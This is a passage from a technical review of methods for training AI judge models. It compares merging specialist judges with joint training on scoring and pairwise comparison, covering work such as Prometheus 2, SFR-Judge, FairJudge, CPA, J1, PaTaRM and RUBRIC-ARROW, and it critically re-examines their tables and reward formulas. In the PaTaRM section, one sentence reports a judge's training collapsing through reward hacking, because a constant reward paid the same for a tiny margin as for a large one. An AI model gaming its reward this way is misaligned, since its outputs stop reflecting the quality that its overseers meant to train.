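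The larger gain in pairwise comparison came afterwards, when Trivedi and colleagues had the judge write several judgments of the same answer and trained it to prefer those with the correct score. After two rounds, the judge scored 76% on RewardBench and its correlation with human judgments reached 0.52. They compare the merged judge with the untrained model and with other ways of continuing the training, so their results are better evidence for the later training than for the merge.

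Li and Sun (2024), in *EasyJudge*, used DARE to merge two judges based on Llama-3-8B, one trained on 10,000 scored answers and the other on 5,000 comparisons. They wanted the judge to run on consumer hardware, so after merging they stored its parameters at lower precision. EasyJudge agreed with the labels on 71.83% of PandaLM's test pairs, about the same as Auto-J's 71.47%. In scoring, its correlation was 0.679, higher than Auto-J's 0.591. Li and Sun don't compare merging with joint training. Zangooei and colleagues count EasyJudge among the systems that adopted the Prometheus 2 recipe, but Li and Sun don't cite Prometheus 2 and may have arrived at the idea independently.

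## SFR-Judge, FairJudge and CPA: training on both formats together

In the Prometheus 2 experiments, Kim and colleagues found that a judge trained on both formats together scored worse than a merged one. SFR-Judge and FairJudge were later trained on both formats together with good results, but their developers did not build merged judges from the same data. Zangooei and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same data when they proposed Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation (CPA) in October 2026, and joint training beat merging on all six criteria they tested.

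### SFR-Judge

In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained SFR-Judge to score single answers, compare pairs and answer yes-or-no questions about an answer. They are not the group behind PandaLM. The paper first appeared in September 2024, four months after Prometheus 2.

The training data came from 22 existing datasets. For each item, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a general chat model, wrote 20 evaluations. Evaluations with the correct verdict became good examples, and those with a wrong one became bad examples.

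Supervised training shows a model only good examples. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a good and a bad evaluation of the same item, and makes the good one more likely relative to the bad one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Wang and colleagues added the two losses together, so each of their 680,000 pairs served both purposes at once. (Zangooei and colleagues describe the method as supervised training followed by DPO, but the published loss has no separate stages.)

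Seventy percent of the pairs contained written feedback and a verdict. Another 15% contained only the verdict, because in a long evaluation a few words determine the verdict and the rest can dilute the training signal. The last 15% reversed the task, so the judge had to reconstruct the answer or answers from an evaluation.

Wang and colleagues removed parts of this recipe from the 8-billion-parameter judge to see what each contributed.

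| Training of the 8B judge | Average pairwise accuracy (%) | Average yes-or-no accuracy (%) | Average score correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 82.4 | 0.55 |
| Supervised only | 73.2 | 82.8 | 0.66 |
| Supervised and DPO, without verdict-only pairs | 76.3 | 84.3 | 0.68 |
| Supervised and DPO, without reconstruction | 80.3 | 84.8 | 0.70 |
| Full recipe | 80.9 | 85.4 | 0.68 |

Supervised training produced most of the gain in scoring but only 1.9 of the 9.6 points gained in comparison. DPO produced nearly all the rest of the gain in comparison. This matters for merging because Kim and colleagues used only supervised training in their joint run.

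The table has no row for a judge trained on only one format, so it can't show whether scoring and comparing helped or hindered each other in SFR-Judge. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Park and colleagues that adding single ratings to the training data improves pairwise evaluation, but do not repeat the test.

SFR-Judge also did better than Prometheus 2. The 8B judge averaged 80.9% on seven comparison benchmarks and a correlation of 0.68 on scoring benchmarks, against 69.9% and 0.63 for Prometheus-2-8x7B. Its verdict stayed the same in 89.0% of cases when the order of the answers was swapped, against 76.7%. But the Llama model that SFR-Judge-8B started from already reached 71.3% in comparison before it was trained as a judge, more than either Prometheus 2 judge. SFR-Judge had a newer base model and far more varied data, so it could have done better however its developers had combined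 the formats.

The accuracy figures are also slightly too high for every judge, because on six of the seven benchmarks Wang and colleagues ran the test in both response orders and reported the better run.

Joint training has remained common. *J1* describes judges that learn both formats from the same preference pairs, and *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) describes judges trained on five evaluation tasks, including pairwise comparison and single ratings.

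### FairJudge

A jointly trained judge can still contradict itself. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3, a large general model, judged two shortened versions of a sentence about manufacturers. It gave one a 6 and the other an 8 when scoring them separately, but declared a tie when comparing them.

Yang and colleagues trained FairJudge, in versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, to avoid such conflicts. They began with supervised training, then used DPO, with judgments swayed by the order, length or formatting of the answers as the bad examples. The last stage used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several outputs for the same input and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

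They describe the GRPO reward as one that favors agreement between a judge's scores and its choices. The formula they print does something less direct:

Reward for a choice: 2 if it matches the order of the reference scores, otherwise 0

Reward for a score: max(0, 2 − |reference score − judge's score|)

A further rule gives 2 points for an exact match when the judge outputs a bare label without feedback.

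Suppose the reference scores are 8 for answer A and 6 for answer B. A judge that chooses A earns 2 points. If it then scores A at 7 and B at 8, it earns 1 point for the first score and 0 for the second. These scores contradict its choice of A, but it keeps the full reward for that choice because the formula doesn't compare the two.

Training both formats toward the same reference should still reduce contradictions, since a judge that always matched the reference would never contradict itself. It also addresses a problem with rewarding only agreement between the formats, which is that a judge could earn the full reward by giving every answer a 5 and calling every pair a tie.

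On their own benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that FairJudge-8B's scores and choices agreed in 65.5% of cases, compared with 60.6% for the untrained model. They don't report this figure for a version without the GRPO stage, so we don't know how much of the 4.9-point gain came from the reward.

FairJudge reports that without the GRPO stage, the 8B model's accuracy, measured as agreement with the reference verdicts, fell from 76.8% to 74.5% on PandaLM's test set, from 78.8% to 76.8% on the test set of another judge, JudgeLM, and from 71.5% to 68.9% on the paper's own benchmark.

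The loss on their own benchmark was much larger in macro-F1, which fell from 67.6 to 59.7. The F1 score for a verdict combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of cases deserving the verdict that it finds. Macro-F1 averages the scores for the three verdicts (A, B and tie), giving each the same weight however rare it is. The last stage therefore probably helped most with ties, which made up only 3.9% of the sampled training data.

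### CPA: comparisons that train a scoring judge

Zangooei and colleagues had the narrower aim of building small, cheap judges that check single steps in an AI agent's work against one yes-or-no criterion, such as whether an answer is safe. Such a judge usually has only one answer to evaluate, so it has to score it.

They worried that ordinary scoring data does not show the judge what separates a passing answer from a failing one. For example, one answer may be safe, short and about cooking, and another unsafe, long and about chemistry. The labels are correct, but a judge trained on them could learn that long answers about chemistry fail. If two answers to the same question differed only in safety, safety would be the only explanation for their different labels.

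CPA builds such pairs from scoring data, where each item has a question, an answer, a criterion and a label. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes a new answer to the same question that should have the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then compares the two answers in both orders and picks the one that meets the criterion. If both verdicts match the original label, the pair enters the training set in both orders. Otherwise, DeepSeek-V3.2 writes another answer, and CPA drops the item after a fixed number of failed attempts.

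Every training example also needs written feedback. For each scored item, CPA samples feedback from Qwen3-8B, the model that will become the judge, until it has two versions that lead to the correct verdict. It uses feedback from DeepSeek-R1 only when Qwen3-8B fails to produce these. Zangooei and colleagues then shuffle the scored items and pairs into one training set, fine-tune a separate judge for each criterion, and use the trained judges only for scoring.

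Each scored item appears twice in the datasets, once with each version of the feedback, so each judge was trained on only 396 to 700 distinct items. Between 85% and 99% of the items produced an accepted pair, depending on the criterion.

The example pair that Zangooei and colleagues give differs in more than whether each answer meets the criterion, although they say that their pairs differ only in that respect and keep style, length and topic the same. For a question about how to pickpocket a stranger, the original answer, labeled unsafe, explains that you must be in the same room, within 10 feet and unobserved. The new answer refuses, calls pickpocketing illegal and harmful, and offers advice on protecting belongings. A judge could tell the two apart by detecting the refusal, without assessing whether the first answer is dangerous. The audit would not catch this because it checks the labels,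 not what else changed between the answers.

The audit also relies on a comparison to confirm an absolute label. If the replacement for an unsafe answer is only less unsafe, an auditor who has to pick the safe answer will probably pick the replacement in both orders, and the pair would pass with a wrong label.

### The curvature argument

Zangooei and colleagues also offer a theory of when joint training should beat merging. Training adjusts a model's parameters to minimize a loss, a number that measures the model's errors on the training data. Scoring and comparing have separate losses, which reach their minimums at different parameter values. Near its minimum, each loss is roughly bowl-shaped, and its curvature measures how steeply the loss rises as a parameter moves away from that minimum.

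Let s be the best value of one parameter for scoring and c its best value for comparing. If the losses have curvatures H(s) and H(c), and scoring examples make up a share w of the joint training data, then joint training ends at

joint = [w × H(s) × s + (1 − w) × H(c) × c] / [w × H(s) + (1 − w) × H(c)].

For a whole model, s and c are lists of parameters and the curvatures are matrices, but the formula has the same form. In joint training, each format pulls the parameters toward its own best values, and pulls harder where its loss has higher curvature. Merging moves every parameter the same fraction of the way from one judge to the other, regardless of curvature. If the curvatures are equal, the two methods give the same result.

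Take two parameters whose best value is 0 for scoring and 1 for comparing, with equal weights.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the scoring loss | 4 | 1 |
| Curvature of the comparison loss | 1 | 4 |
| Joint training ends at | 1 / (4 + 1) = 0.2 | 4 / (1 + 4) = 0.8 |
| Merging ends at | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Joint training keeps each parameter close to the optimum of the task that is more sensitive to it, which is scoring for parameter 1 and comparison for parameter 2. Each parameter adds an excess loss of half the curvature times the squared distance from the task's optimum. For scoring, the total is 0.08 + 0.32 = 0.40 after joint training and 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 after merging. The totals for comparison are the same, so joint training is better on both tasks.

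Joint training's advantage over merging is less certain if the judge only has to score. A merge that gives the scoring judge 75% of the weight puts both parameters at 0.25, where the excess scoring loss is about 0.16, and a judge trained on scoring alone has no excess loss. In this simplified picture, adding comparisons can only make a judge worse at scoring. The formula alone gives no reason to expect joint training to beat merging at every weight.

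### Why merging can help

The missing ingredient is noise. A judge trained on a few hundred items lands near the best parameters for scoring, with an error that depends on which items happened to be in the data. Averaging two judges can cancel part of this error. If both errors have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, and the scoring judge has weight λ in the merge, then

variance after merging = [λ² + (1 − λ)² + 2λ(1 − λ)ρ] × variance of one judge.

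With equal weights, the bracketed term is (1 + ρ)/2, so merging halves the variance if the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) but removes only 5% of it if ρ = 0.9.

The best merge balances this reduction against the loss from moving away from the scoring optimum. Zangooei and colleagues combine the two in a ratio, κ = v(1 − ρ)/b, where v is the loss due to noise and b is the loss due to the distance between the two optima. The best weight for the scoring judge is (1 + κ)/(1 + 2κ). If v and b are equal, this weight is 0.67 when the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and 0.92 when ρ = 0.9.

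Zangooei and colleagues argue that CPA's data favors joint training. Each pair comes from a scored item, so a judge that scores both answers correctly will also choose correctly between them. The optima for the two tasks should therefore be close together, and the errors of the two separate judges should be strongly correlated, so merging them would cancel little noise. The pairs should also make the comparison loss steep for parameters that encode the criterion and shallow for those that encode style or length. Joint training could then use the comparisons to refine the criterion and the scoring data to learn everything else.

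Their formula implies that joint training beats merging at every weight, but they call this a conjecture. The formula assumes that both losses are exactly quadratic and ignores the limits that LoRA, their fine-tuning method, places on how the parameters can change. They did not measure the curvatures or the correlation of the errors, so their experiments test the prediction but not the mechanism behind it.

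### Results on six criteria

The criteria were whether a text reads as human-written, contains no criminal content, is safe, makes no claims unsupported by its source, fills in a software tool's parameters from information it was given, and is factually correct. Each dataset had equal numbers of yes and no labels. The table gives macro-F1 for scoring, averaged over ten runs of each trained judge. For merging, it gives the score from the best of three weights on each criterion.

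| Criterion | Untrained | Scoring only | Comparison only | Best merge | Joint (CPA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads as human-written | 64.0 | 71.0 | 64.7 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| No criminal content | 67.5 | 89.4 | 68.3 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| Safe | 76.4 | 88.6 | 79.7 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| No unsupported claims | 88.7 | 94.9 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 99.6 |
| Tool parameters | 71.6 | 88.8 | 70.4 | 86.6 | 89.9 |
| Factually correct | 78.5 | 94.5 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
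| Average | 74.5 | 87.9 | 75.9 | 86.6 | 90.4 |

Ordinary training on scores produced 13.4 of the 15.9 points of improvement over the untrained model. Training on comparisons alone hardly helped with scoring. Adding the same comparisons to the scoring data brought another 2.5 points on average, though the gain for safety was no larger than the usual variation between runs.

Joint training beat the best merge by 3.8 points on average. Its lead was largest for unsupported claims, at 8.7 points, and smallest for human-sounding text, at 0.7 points, which is within the variation between runs.

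Merging did worse than training on scores alone for four of the six criteria. The average rose with the scoring judge's weight, from 81.3 at 0.25 to 83.4 at 0.5 and 86.6 at 0.75. Zangooei and colleagues didn't test weights between 0.75 and 1, although the best merge lies in that range under their theory when errors are strongly correlated. A merge at 0.9 might have matched or slightly beaten the scoring judge, and the claim that joint training wins "at every tested merge weight" covers only three weights.

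The results for unsupported claims don't fit the theory well. If the scoring loss is bowl-shaped, a merged judge should never do worse than both of the judges it combines. At a weight of 0.25, the merged judge's macro-F1 was 87.7, below the comparing judge's 90.8 and the scoring judge's 94.9. Macro-F1 is not the loss, and that merge had only three runs, but the gap suggests that a bowl shape is a poor approximation for this criterion. The merging method, DARE-linear, also dropped a random 10% of the parameter changes, which the theory doesn't account for.

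Zangooei and colleagues also compared CPA with general models that they prompted to judge but did not train. The best of these, Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged 78.6, and GPT 5.6 averaged 76.1. Training on pairwise comparisons added little to CPA's 11.8-point lead over Gemini, since the judge trained only on scores already led Gemini by 9.3 points.

Unusual labels may also explain part of the lead. The label for human-sounding text comes from a majority vote of five frontier models on whether the text read as AI-generated, regardless of who wrote it. GPT 5.6 scored 35.9 on this criterion, barely above the 33.3 a judge would get by giving every text the same verdict.

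### New answers or a new format?

CPA adds both newly written answers and the pairwise format to the scoring data. Each new answer has a known label, so Zangooei and colleagues could have added it as another item to score. They don't report such a run, so it is unclear whether the 2.5-point gain required comparisons.

The new answers could plausibly have helped by themselves. In 2020, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had people make minimal edits to texts so that their labels flipped. Classifiers trained on both the original and edited texts relied less on irrelevant features and did better on new kinds of data. Zangooei and colleagues base their method on this work.

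Joint training also lasted longer, because the joint dataset was nearly twice as large as the scoring dataset and all judges went through their data four times. The joint judge for unsupported claims received about 385 parameter updates, compared with about 200 for the scoring judge. A fairer test would give the scoring judge the same number of updates.

Zangooei and colleagues measured variation by running the same trained judge ten times. They trained each judge only once, so the results don't show how much training with a different random seed would change them. They also tried six combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each criterion and reported the best, which would inflate the results if they used the test items to choose it.

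For factual correctness, the questions overlap between training and testing. The source, TruthfulQA, gives a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, and Zangooei and colleagues split the data by answer, so one may be in the training set and the other in the test set. No test answer enters a training pair, but an answer newly written for a pair could closely resemble one. For example, if the training set contains the correct answer to a question about cracking knuckles, DeepSeek-V3.2 has to write a wrong one. The obvious wrong answer is that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, which may also be the answer in the test set. Only the joint judge and the two judges with comparison training would have trained on the new answer, so part of the joint judge's 3.2-point gain on this criterion may come from the overlap.

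### Does CPA contradict Prometheus 2?

Zangooei and colleagues say that it doesn't, and the two experiments do differ in almost every respect.

| | Prometheus 2 | CPA |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B | Qwen3-8B |
| Scope of each judge | Many criteria | One criterion |
| Score | 1 to 5 | Yes or no |
| Training examples | 100,000 scores and 200,000 comparisons | 792 to 1,400 scores and 746 to 1,284 comparisons per judge |
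| Pairs | Existing answers with different scores | A labeled answer and a new one written to have the opposite label |
| Use after training | Scoring and comparing | Scoring only |
| Scoring by the merged judge | Better than the scoring specialist on average | Worse than the scoring specialist on average |

With so many differences, both results can be correct. Zangooei and colleagues' explanation of why the results differ is less convincing. They call the two Prometheus 2 datasets disjoint, which would make the two judges' errors weakly correlated and so favor merging. But the comparisons reused the scored answers and took their labels from the scores, so a judge that scored every answer correctly would also get every pair right. Zangooei and colleagues rely on this same property to argue that CPA's two optima are close together, yet merging still performed better in Prometheus 2.

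The datasets still differ in some ways. The paired answers in Prometheus 2 can differ in many respects, whereas CPA aims to keep the differences minimal. The Prometheus 2 comparison prompt also omits the descriptions of what each score means, while CPA uses the same criterion text in both formats. Either difference could matter, but neither experiment isolates their effects.

The mix of training data may be a simpler explanation for part of the result. Only a third of the examples in the Prometheus 2 joint run were scores, so w in the curvature formula was 1/3. If the curvatures were equal, joint training would end two-thirds of the way from the scoring optimum to the comparison optimum, whereas an equal merge stops halfway. Loss grows with the square of the distance, so the joint judge's excess scoring loss would be (2/3)² / (1/2)² ≈ 1.8 times the merged judge's. In CPA, by contrast, slightly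 more than half of the examples were scores.

The mix can't explain everything, because it should have made the joint judge better at comparing, yet the larger merged Prometheus 2 judge was ahead in comparison too. In a later experiment by Pombal and colleagues, a jointly trained judge also trailed the merged one, but that experiment used the same two datasets, so it doesn't help separate the effect of the mix from that of the training method.

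Joint training has also outperformed merging outside the field of judges that write feedback. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) tests an encoder that makes its decision in a single pass, comparing several merges of four specialists with one model trained on all their data. The best merge whose settings had not been tuned on the test items used TIES and kept 64% of the specialists' gains. Joint training did 56 percentage points better. Averaging the specialists' predictions instead of their parameters didn't close the gap either. The joint model had the advantage of seeing all the extra training data, which no single specialist did, but so did the jointly trained Prometheus 2 judge, which performed worse than the merged one.

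## J1: scoring and comparing learned from the same preference pairs

Prometheus 2 and CPA learned to score from labeled scores and to compare from labeled pairs, so the two formats were trained on different data. J1, by Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta, removed that difference by training a scoring judge and a comparing judge from the same base model on the same 22,000 preference pairs with GRPO. The scoring judge does clearly better on the strict count, which treats ties and verdict flips as failures. When ties and flips get half credit, the two judges perform about equally.

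### The training pairs

Each pair has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. About 5,000 of the prompts are maths problems, for which the worse answer reached the wrong result. The other 17,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For these, a language model altered the prompt and wrote a good answer to the altered version. That answer was then used as the worse answer to the original prompt. In the paper's example, the original prompt describes three objects in an impossible arrangement and asks whether it is possible. The altered prompt describes a possible arrangement, so its correct answer, "possible", is wrong for the original.

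Nobody has to label these pairs, but most of the bad answers respond to a different question. A judge could learn to spot that flaw without learning to compare two serious attempts at the same question. The data also contains no ties. These weaknesses affect both scoring and pairwise comparison, so they don't obviously favor either format.

### The rewards

J1 judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, but the reward depends only on the verdict.

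| Judge | When an output earns 1 point |
|---|---|
| Comparing | The verdict names the better answer |
| Comparing, with a consistency reward | The verdicts name the better answer in both orders |
| Scoring | The better answer gets the higher score |

The scoring judge reads the two answers in separate calls and gives each a score from 0 to 10, with up to one decimal place. If the better answer gets 7.5 and the worse one gets 6, both of the judge's outputs receive a point. If the worse answer gets 8 instead, neither output receives a point, even though the 7.5 may have been reasonable.

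This reward trains the judge to put answers in the right order, not to score them on a fixed scale. Scores of 9 and 8 receive the same reward as scores of 3 and 2, and nothing makes a 7 mean the same on two different prompts. J1 can therefore show how well a scoring judge ranks answers to one prompt, but not whether its scores could be used with a fixed pass mark.

To see whether the type of output matters by itself, Whitehouse and colleagues also trained an 8B judge that sees both answers and scores each. It averaged 61.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 61.8% for the judge that outputs a choice, so the type of output mattered little, at least at this size. These averages are calculated from the individual benchmark results because the paper's printed averages are about two points too high.

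### Ties and flips

The main test is PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 answer pairs from benchmarks in maths, science, coding and following instructions. The last column of the table is this report's own calculation from the published figures. It gives ties half credit and averages the comparing judge's accuracy over both answer orders.

| Judge | Accuracy in each order (%) | Position-consistent accuracy (%) | Flips or ties (%) | Accuracy with half credit (%) |
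|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, comparing | 59.2 and 58.4 | 39.1 | 36.8 | 58.8 |
| 8B, scoring | – | 53.8 | 9.4 | 58.5 |
| 70B, comparing | 72.9 and 72.3 | 61.2 | 21.9 | 72.6 |
| 70B, scoring | – | 65.0 | 13.7 | 71.9 |
| 32B, comparing | 74.6 and 74.2 | 65.2 | 14.5 | 74.4 |
| 32B, scoring | – | 69.3 | 13.0 | 75.8 |

The 8B and 70B judges started from Llama models. The 32B judges started from the newer Qwen3 and appear in the version of the paper that Whitehouse and colleagues published at ICLR 2026.

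On position-consistent accuracy, the scoring judge leads by 14.7 points at 8B and by about 4 at the other two sizes. With half credit, it trails by 0.3 points at 8B and 0.7 at 70B, and leads by 1.4 at 32B. Much of its advantage thus comes from the strict measure, because it ties less often than the comparing judge flips.

Whitehouse and colleagues also point out that comparison does better if each pair is judged once, in a random order. At 70B, it then leads scoring by 72.9% to 65.0%, but this count gives scoring no credit for ties.

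The similar accuracies in the two orders do not rule out position bias. The better answer comes first in about half the PPE pairs, so even a judge that always chose the first answer would score about 50% in either order. The published flip rates are also a little low. For the 8B model, the other columns imply that the judge was right in exactly one order on 39.4% of pairs, but only 36.8% are reported as flips. Outputs without a usable verdict could account for the difference.

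On JudgeBench, the 8B comparing judge was right on 63.1% of pairs in one order, 51.4% in the other, and 42.0% in both, and its verdict flipped on 27.7%. By the same half-credit calculation, the scoring judge leads at 8B, by 61.7% to 57.3%, and the comparing judge leads at 70B, by 70.8% to 68.3%. The benchmark has only 350 pairs, so these leads amount to about 15 and 9 pairs, too few to show that the better format depends on model size.

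### Training away position bias

Scoring judges have no position bias, so the remedies for it apply only to comparing judges. Whitehouse and colleagues tried two on the 8B comparing judge: showing it every pair in both orders, and rewarding it only when it was right in both orders. The averages in this table are again calculated from the published results.

| Training of the 8B comparing judge | PPE: right in both orders (%) | PPE: flips (%) | PPE: average accuracy (%) | JudgeBench: right in both orders (%) | JudgeBench: flips (%) | JudgeBench: average accuracy (%) |
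|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 44.1 | 54.4 | 32.3 | 37.4 | 54.9 |
| Each pair in one random order | 38.3 | 36.7 | 58.0 | 36.6 | 32.9 | 53.9 |
| Each pair in both orders | 39.1 | 36.8 | 58.8 | 42.0 | 27.7 | 57.3 |
| Consistency reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 58.3 | 45.4 | 26.0 | 58.5 |

Showing the judge both orders helped on JudgeBench but hardly changed the flip rate on PPE. The consistency reward cut the flip rate on PPE by 8.1 points, but average accuracy fell slightly, because some of the pairs that had flipped were now judged correctly in both orders and others incorrectly in both. On JudgeBench, the judge still did 12 points better in one order than in the other, but the better order had switched.

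Xu and colleagues built a remedy for position bias into the training algorithm for their judge, J4R. Ordinary GRPO treats the two orders of a pair as unrelated inputs. If a judge always picks the first answer, all its outputs are right in one order and wrong in the other. Every output within an order then gets the same reward, so none is above average and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

Their version, EIS-GRPO (for "equivalent initial state"), samples 16 outputs in each order and calculates an output's advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces it, from two comparisons:

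advantage = (reward − mean for both orders) / spread for both orders + (reward − mean for this order) / spread for this order

For the judge that always picks the first answer, the mean and spread (standard deviation) of the rewards over both orders are both 0.5. Its right outputs get an advantage of +1 and its wrong ones −1, so training now discourages the judge from choosing the first answer when it is the worse one.

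Xu and colleagues tested this on JudgeBench, starting from CompassJudger-7B. The last column adds half the flip rate to the position-consistent accuracy.

| Further training of CompassJudger-7B | Right in both orders (%) | Same verdict in both orders (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 68.9 | 64.7 |
| GRPO, better answer first in half the pairs | 52.0 | 73.4 | 65.3 |
| GRPO, each pair in both orders, twice the training time | 51.7 | 77.7 | 62.9 |
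| EIS-GRPO | 56.9 | 81.1 | 66.3 |

EIS-GRPO is the best of these on every measure, and it needs no more training time than ordinary GRPO on balanced data. It raises position-consistent accuracy by 7.7 points but average accuracy by only 1.6. On ReasoningJudgeBench, the larger benchmark that Xu and colleagues built, the gains are 7.4 and 1.4 points. Someone who runs each comparison only once would therefore notice little improvement.

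### Closer scores and repeated samples

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a 32B "multitask" judge both to score single answers and to compare two answers, using the same preference pairs. It compares two answers by scoring each one, so these scores can be compared with those it gives single answers. In both formats, most scores are between 8 and 10. When the judge sees the two answers together, however, it uses fewer distinct scores and leaves larger gaps between the better answer and the worse one. When it sees only one answer, it has no other answer for contrast, and small differences in quality produce small differences in score.

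Averaging repeated samples helps with this. The 70B scoring judge's strict accuracy on PPE rose from 65.0% with one score per answer to 74.8% with the average of 32. Breaking the single-score ties at random would have raised it to about 71.9%, so roughly 3 points of the gain reflect better ranking. The 70B comparing judge gained only 0.8 points, from 72.9% to 73.7%, with a majority vote over 32 verdicts. Averaging put the scoring judge slightly ahead, but it needed 64 calls per pair, while the comparing judge needed 32.

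One of the printed figures may be wrong, because the overall score is given as 74.8% but the five parts of the benchmark average 77.8%. The error is probably in the coding result, printed as 81.9%. A coding result of 66.9% would bring the average to 74.8%, and would also be close to the comparing judge's 66.5%.

### One judge for both formats

Whitehouse and colleagues report that the multitask judge, trained jointly on scoring and comparison, beats the separate 32B judges in both formats.

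| 32B judge on PPE Correctness | Position-consistent accuracy (%) | Flips or ties (%) | Accuracy with half credit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing only | 65.2 | 14.5 | 74.4 |
| Multitask, comparing | 67.0 | 17.0 | 76.5 |
| Scoring only | 69.3 | 13.0 | 75.8 |
| Multitask, scoring | 70.6 | 10.5 | 75.9 |

With half credit, comparison still improves, by 2.1 points, but the 1.3-point gain in scoring almost disappears. The judge also flips more often in comparison than before. In scoring, joint training reduced the number of ties, but the judge got only about half of the newly decided pairs right. The scoring result differs from Prometheus 2, where joint training made scoring worse, and from CPA, where it made scoring better. Whitehouse and colleagues did not test a merged judge.

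### PaTaRM: comparing a score with an average

J1's reward for scoring is noisy, because a good score for the better answer can go unrewarded if the worse answer is scored badly. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reduces the noise by sampling several scores for each answer and comparing each score with the other answer's average. A score for the better answer earns a reward only if it is above the worse answer's average, and a score for the worse answer only if it is below the better answer's average. The reward is 1.2 for a margin of up to 2 points and 1.4 for a larger one.

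Suppose the worse answer's scores average 5.5 and the better answer gets scores of 5, 7 and 8. The 5 gets no reward, the 7 gets 1.2 and the 8 gets 1.4. When Jian and colleagues instead gave a constant reward of 1.3 for any positive margin over the worse answer's average, the 8B judge's performance collapsed late in training. They attribute this to reward hacking, because a tiny margin then got the same reward as a large one. J1 also uses a constant reward, and Whitehouse and colleagues report no such collapse, so the problem may depend on other parts of the set-up.

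PaTaRM judges write their own criteria for each prompt, in addition to a fixed set for each type of task. Jian and colleagues compare them with a conventional reward model, which outputs a number without written feedback. They trained this model on the same data with the Bradley–Terry model. RM-Bench, the second benchmark below, tests whether a judge notices small errors and ignores style.

| Test | Untrained Qwen3 (%) | Conventional reward model (%) | PaTaRM, scoring (%) | PaTaRM, comparing (%) |
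|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 8B | 78.1 | 86.3 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
| RewardBench, 14B | 81.9 | 89.9 | 87.2 | 89.7 |
| RM-Bench, 8B | 71.0 | 70.3 | 78.7 | – |
| RM-Bench, 14B | 73.2 | 70.9 | 80.3 | – |

The conventional model is better at scoring on RewardBench but much worse on RM-Bench, where it falls below the untrained model. Jian and colleagues trained PaTaRM only to score, yet on RewardBench it does better when it compares than when it scores, by 2.7 points at 8B and 2.5 at 14B. What it learned from scoring therefore carries over to comparison. The gap is only weak evidence that comparison works better, because if tied scores counted as errors, ties on about 5% of pairs would explain it.

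Jian and colleagues also used the judges to pick the best of eight answers. When the small model Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, the 8B PaTaRM's picks won 20.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, while the conventional model's picks won 14.7%. When the stronger GPT-4o-mini wrote them, both judges' picks won about 59.9%.

### RUBRIC-ARROW: learning the criteria as well

*RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains two 8-billion-parameter models in turn. One writes a list of criteria for a prompt, and the other judges whether a single answer meets each of them. While the judge trains, it earns 1 point if its score for an answer falls on the correct side of the other answer's average score, as in PaTaRM. While the writer trains, it earns a point if its list leads the frozen judge to score the better answer higher, minus a penalty if the list is long or repetitive.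 Preference pairs supply all the labels at this stage. Before that, both models go through supervised training, for which GPT-5-mini wrote the judge's labels.

Jiang and colleagues also work out why comparing with an average helps. Let Δ be the true difference between the two answers' mean scores, σ the random spread of single scores, and n the number of samples per answer. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the chance that a score falls on the right side of the other answer's average is

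P = Φ(Δ / (σ√(1 + 1/n))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If Δ equals σ, the chance is 76% with one sample per answer, as in J1's reward, and 83% with eight. It can never exceed 84%, because the score being rewarded is still a single noisy sample.

Yes-or-no criteria produce many ties, since two answers often meet the same number of them. RUBRIC-ARROW therefore replaces each yes or no with the probability of "true" minus the probability of "false". Jiang and colleagues tested the change on two sets of answer pairs about following instructions. The accuracies are calculated from their counts.

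| Test | Pairs | Ties with yes-or-no scores | Strict accuracy, yes or no (%) | Half-credit accuracy, yes or no (%) | Accuracy with probabilities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoBench | 488 | 140 | 63.9 | 78.3 | 83.6 |
| IFBench | 444 | 115 | 57.4 | 70.4 | 70.9 |

On the strict count, using the judge's probabilities adds 20 points on InfoBench and 14 on IFBench. Compared with tossing a coin for each tie, it adds 5.3 points on InfoBench and only 0.5 on IFBench. Jiang and colleagues tested random probabilities as a control and found that they reversed many correct verdicts. But that control also changed verdicts on pairs that were not tied. On the 115 tied IFBench pairs alone, the judge's probabilities picked the better answer 68 times and the random ones 67 times.

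RUBRIC-ARROW averaged 73.1% across ten benchmark categories, up from 69.3% before the reinforcement learning stage. A majority vote over five runs raised the average to 75.6%. An untuned pipeline, in which GPT-4.1-Mini wrote the criteria and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judged, averaged 71.3% when it compared answers but only 42.1% when it scored them. Random guessing would average about 45%, because two of the ten categories ask for the best of four answers instead of the better of two. The 42.1% is therefore probably due more to ties being counted as errors than to bad judgment.

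Both methods also improved the models they helped to train. With PaTaRM's scores as the reward, the base model Qwen2.5-7B rose from 40.1 to 49.2 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. It reached 46.7 with Skywork, a conventional reward model. With RUBRIC-ARROW, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B raised its average result on IFEval and AlpacaEval from 56.1 to 65.4, compared with 63.0 with Skywork.

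## MENLO: scoring two answers side by side

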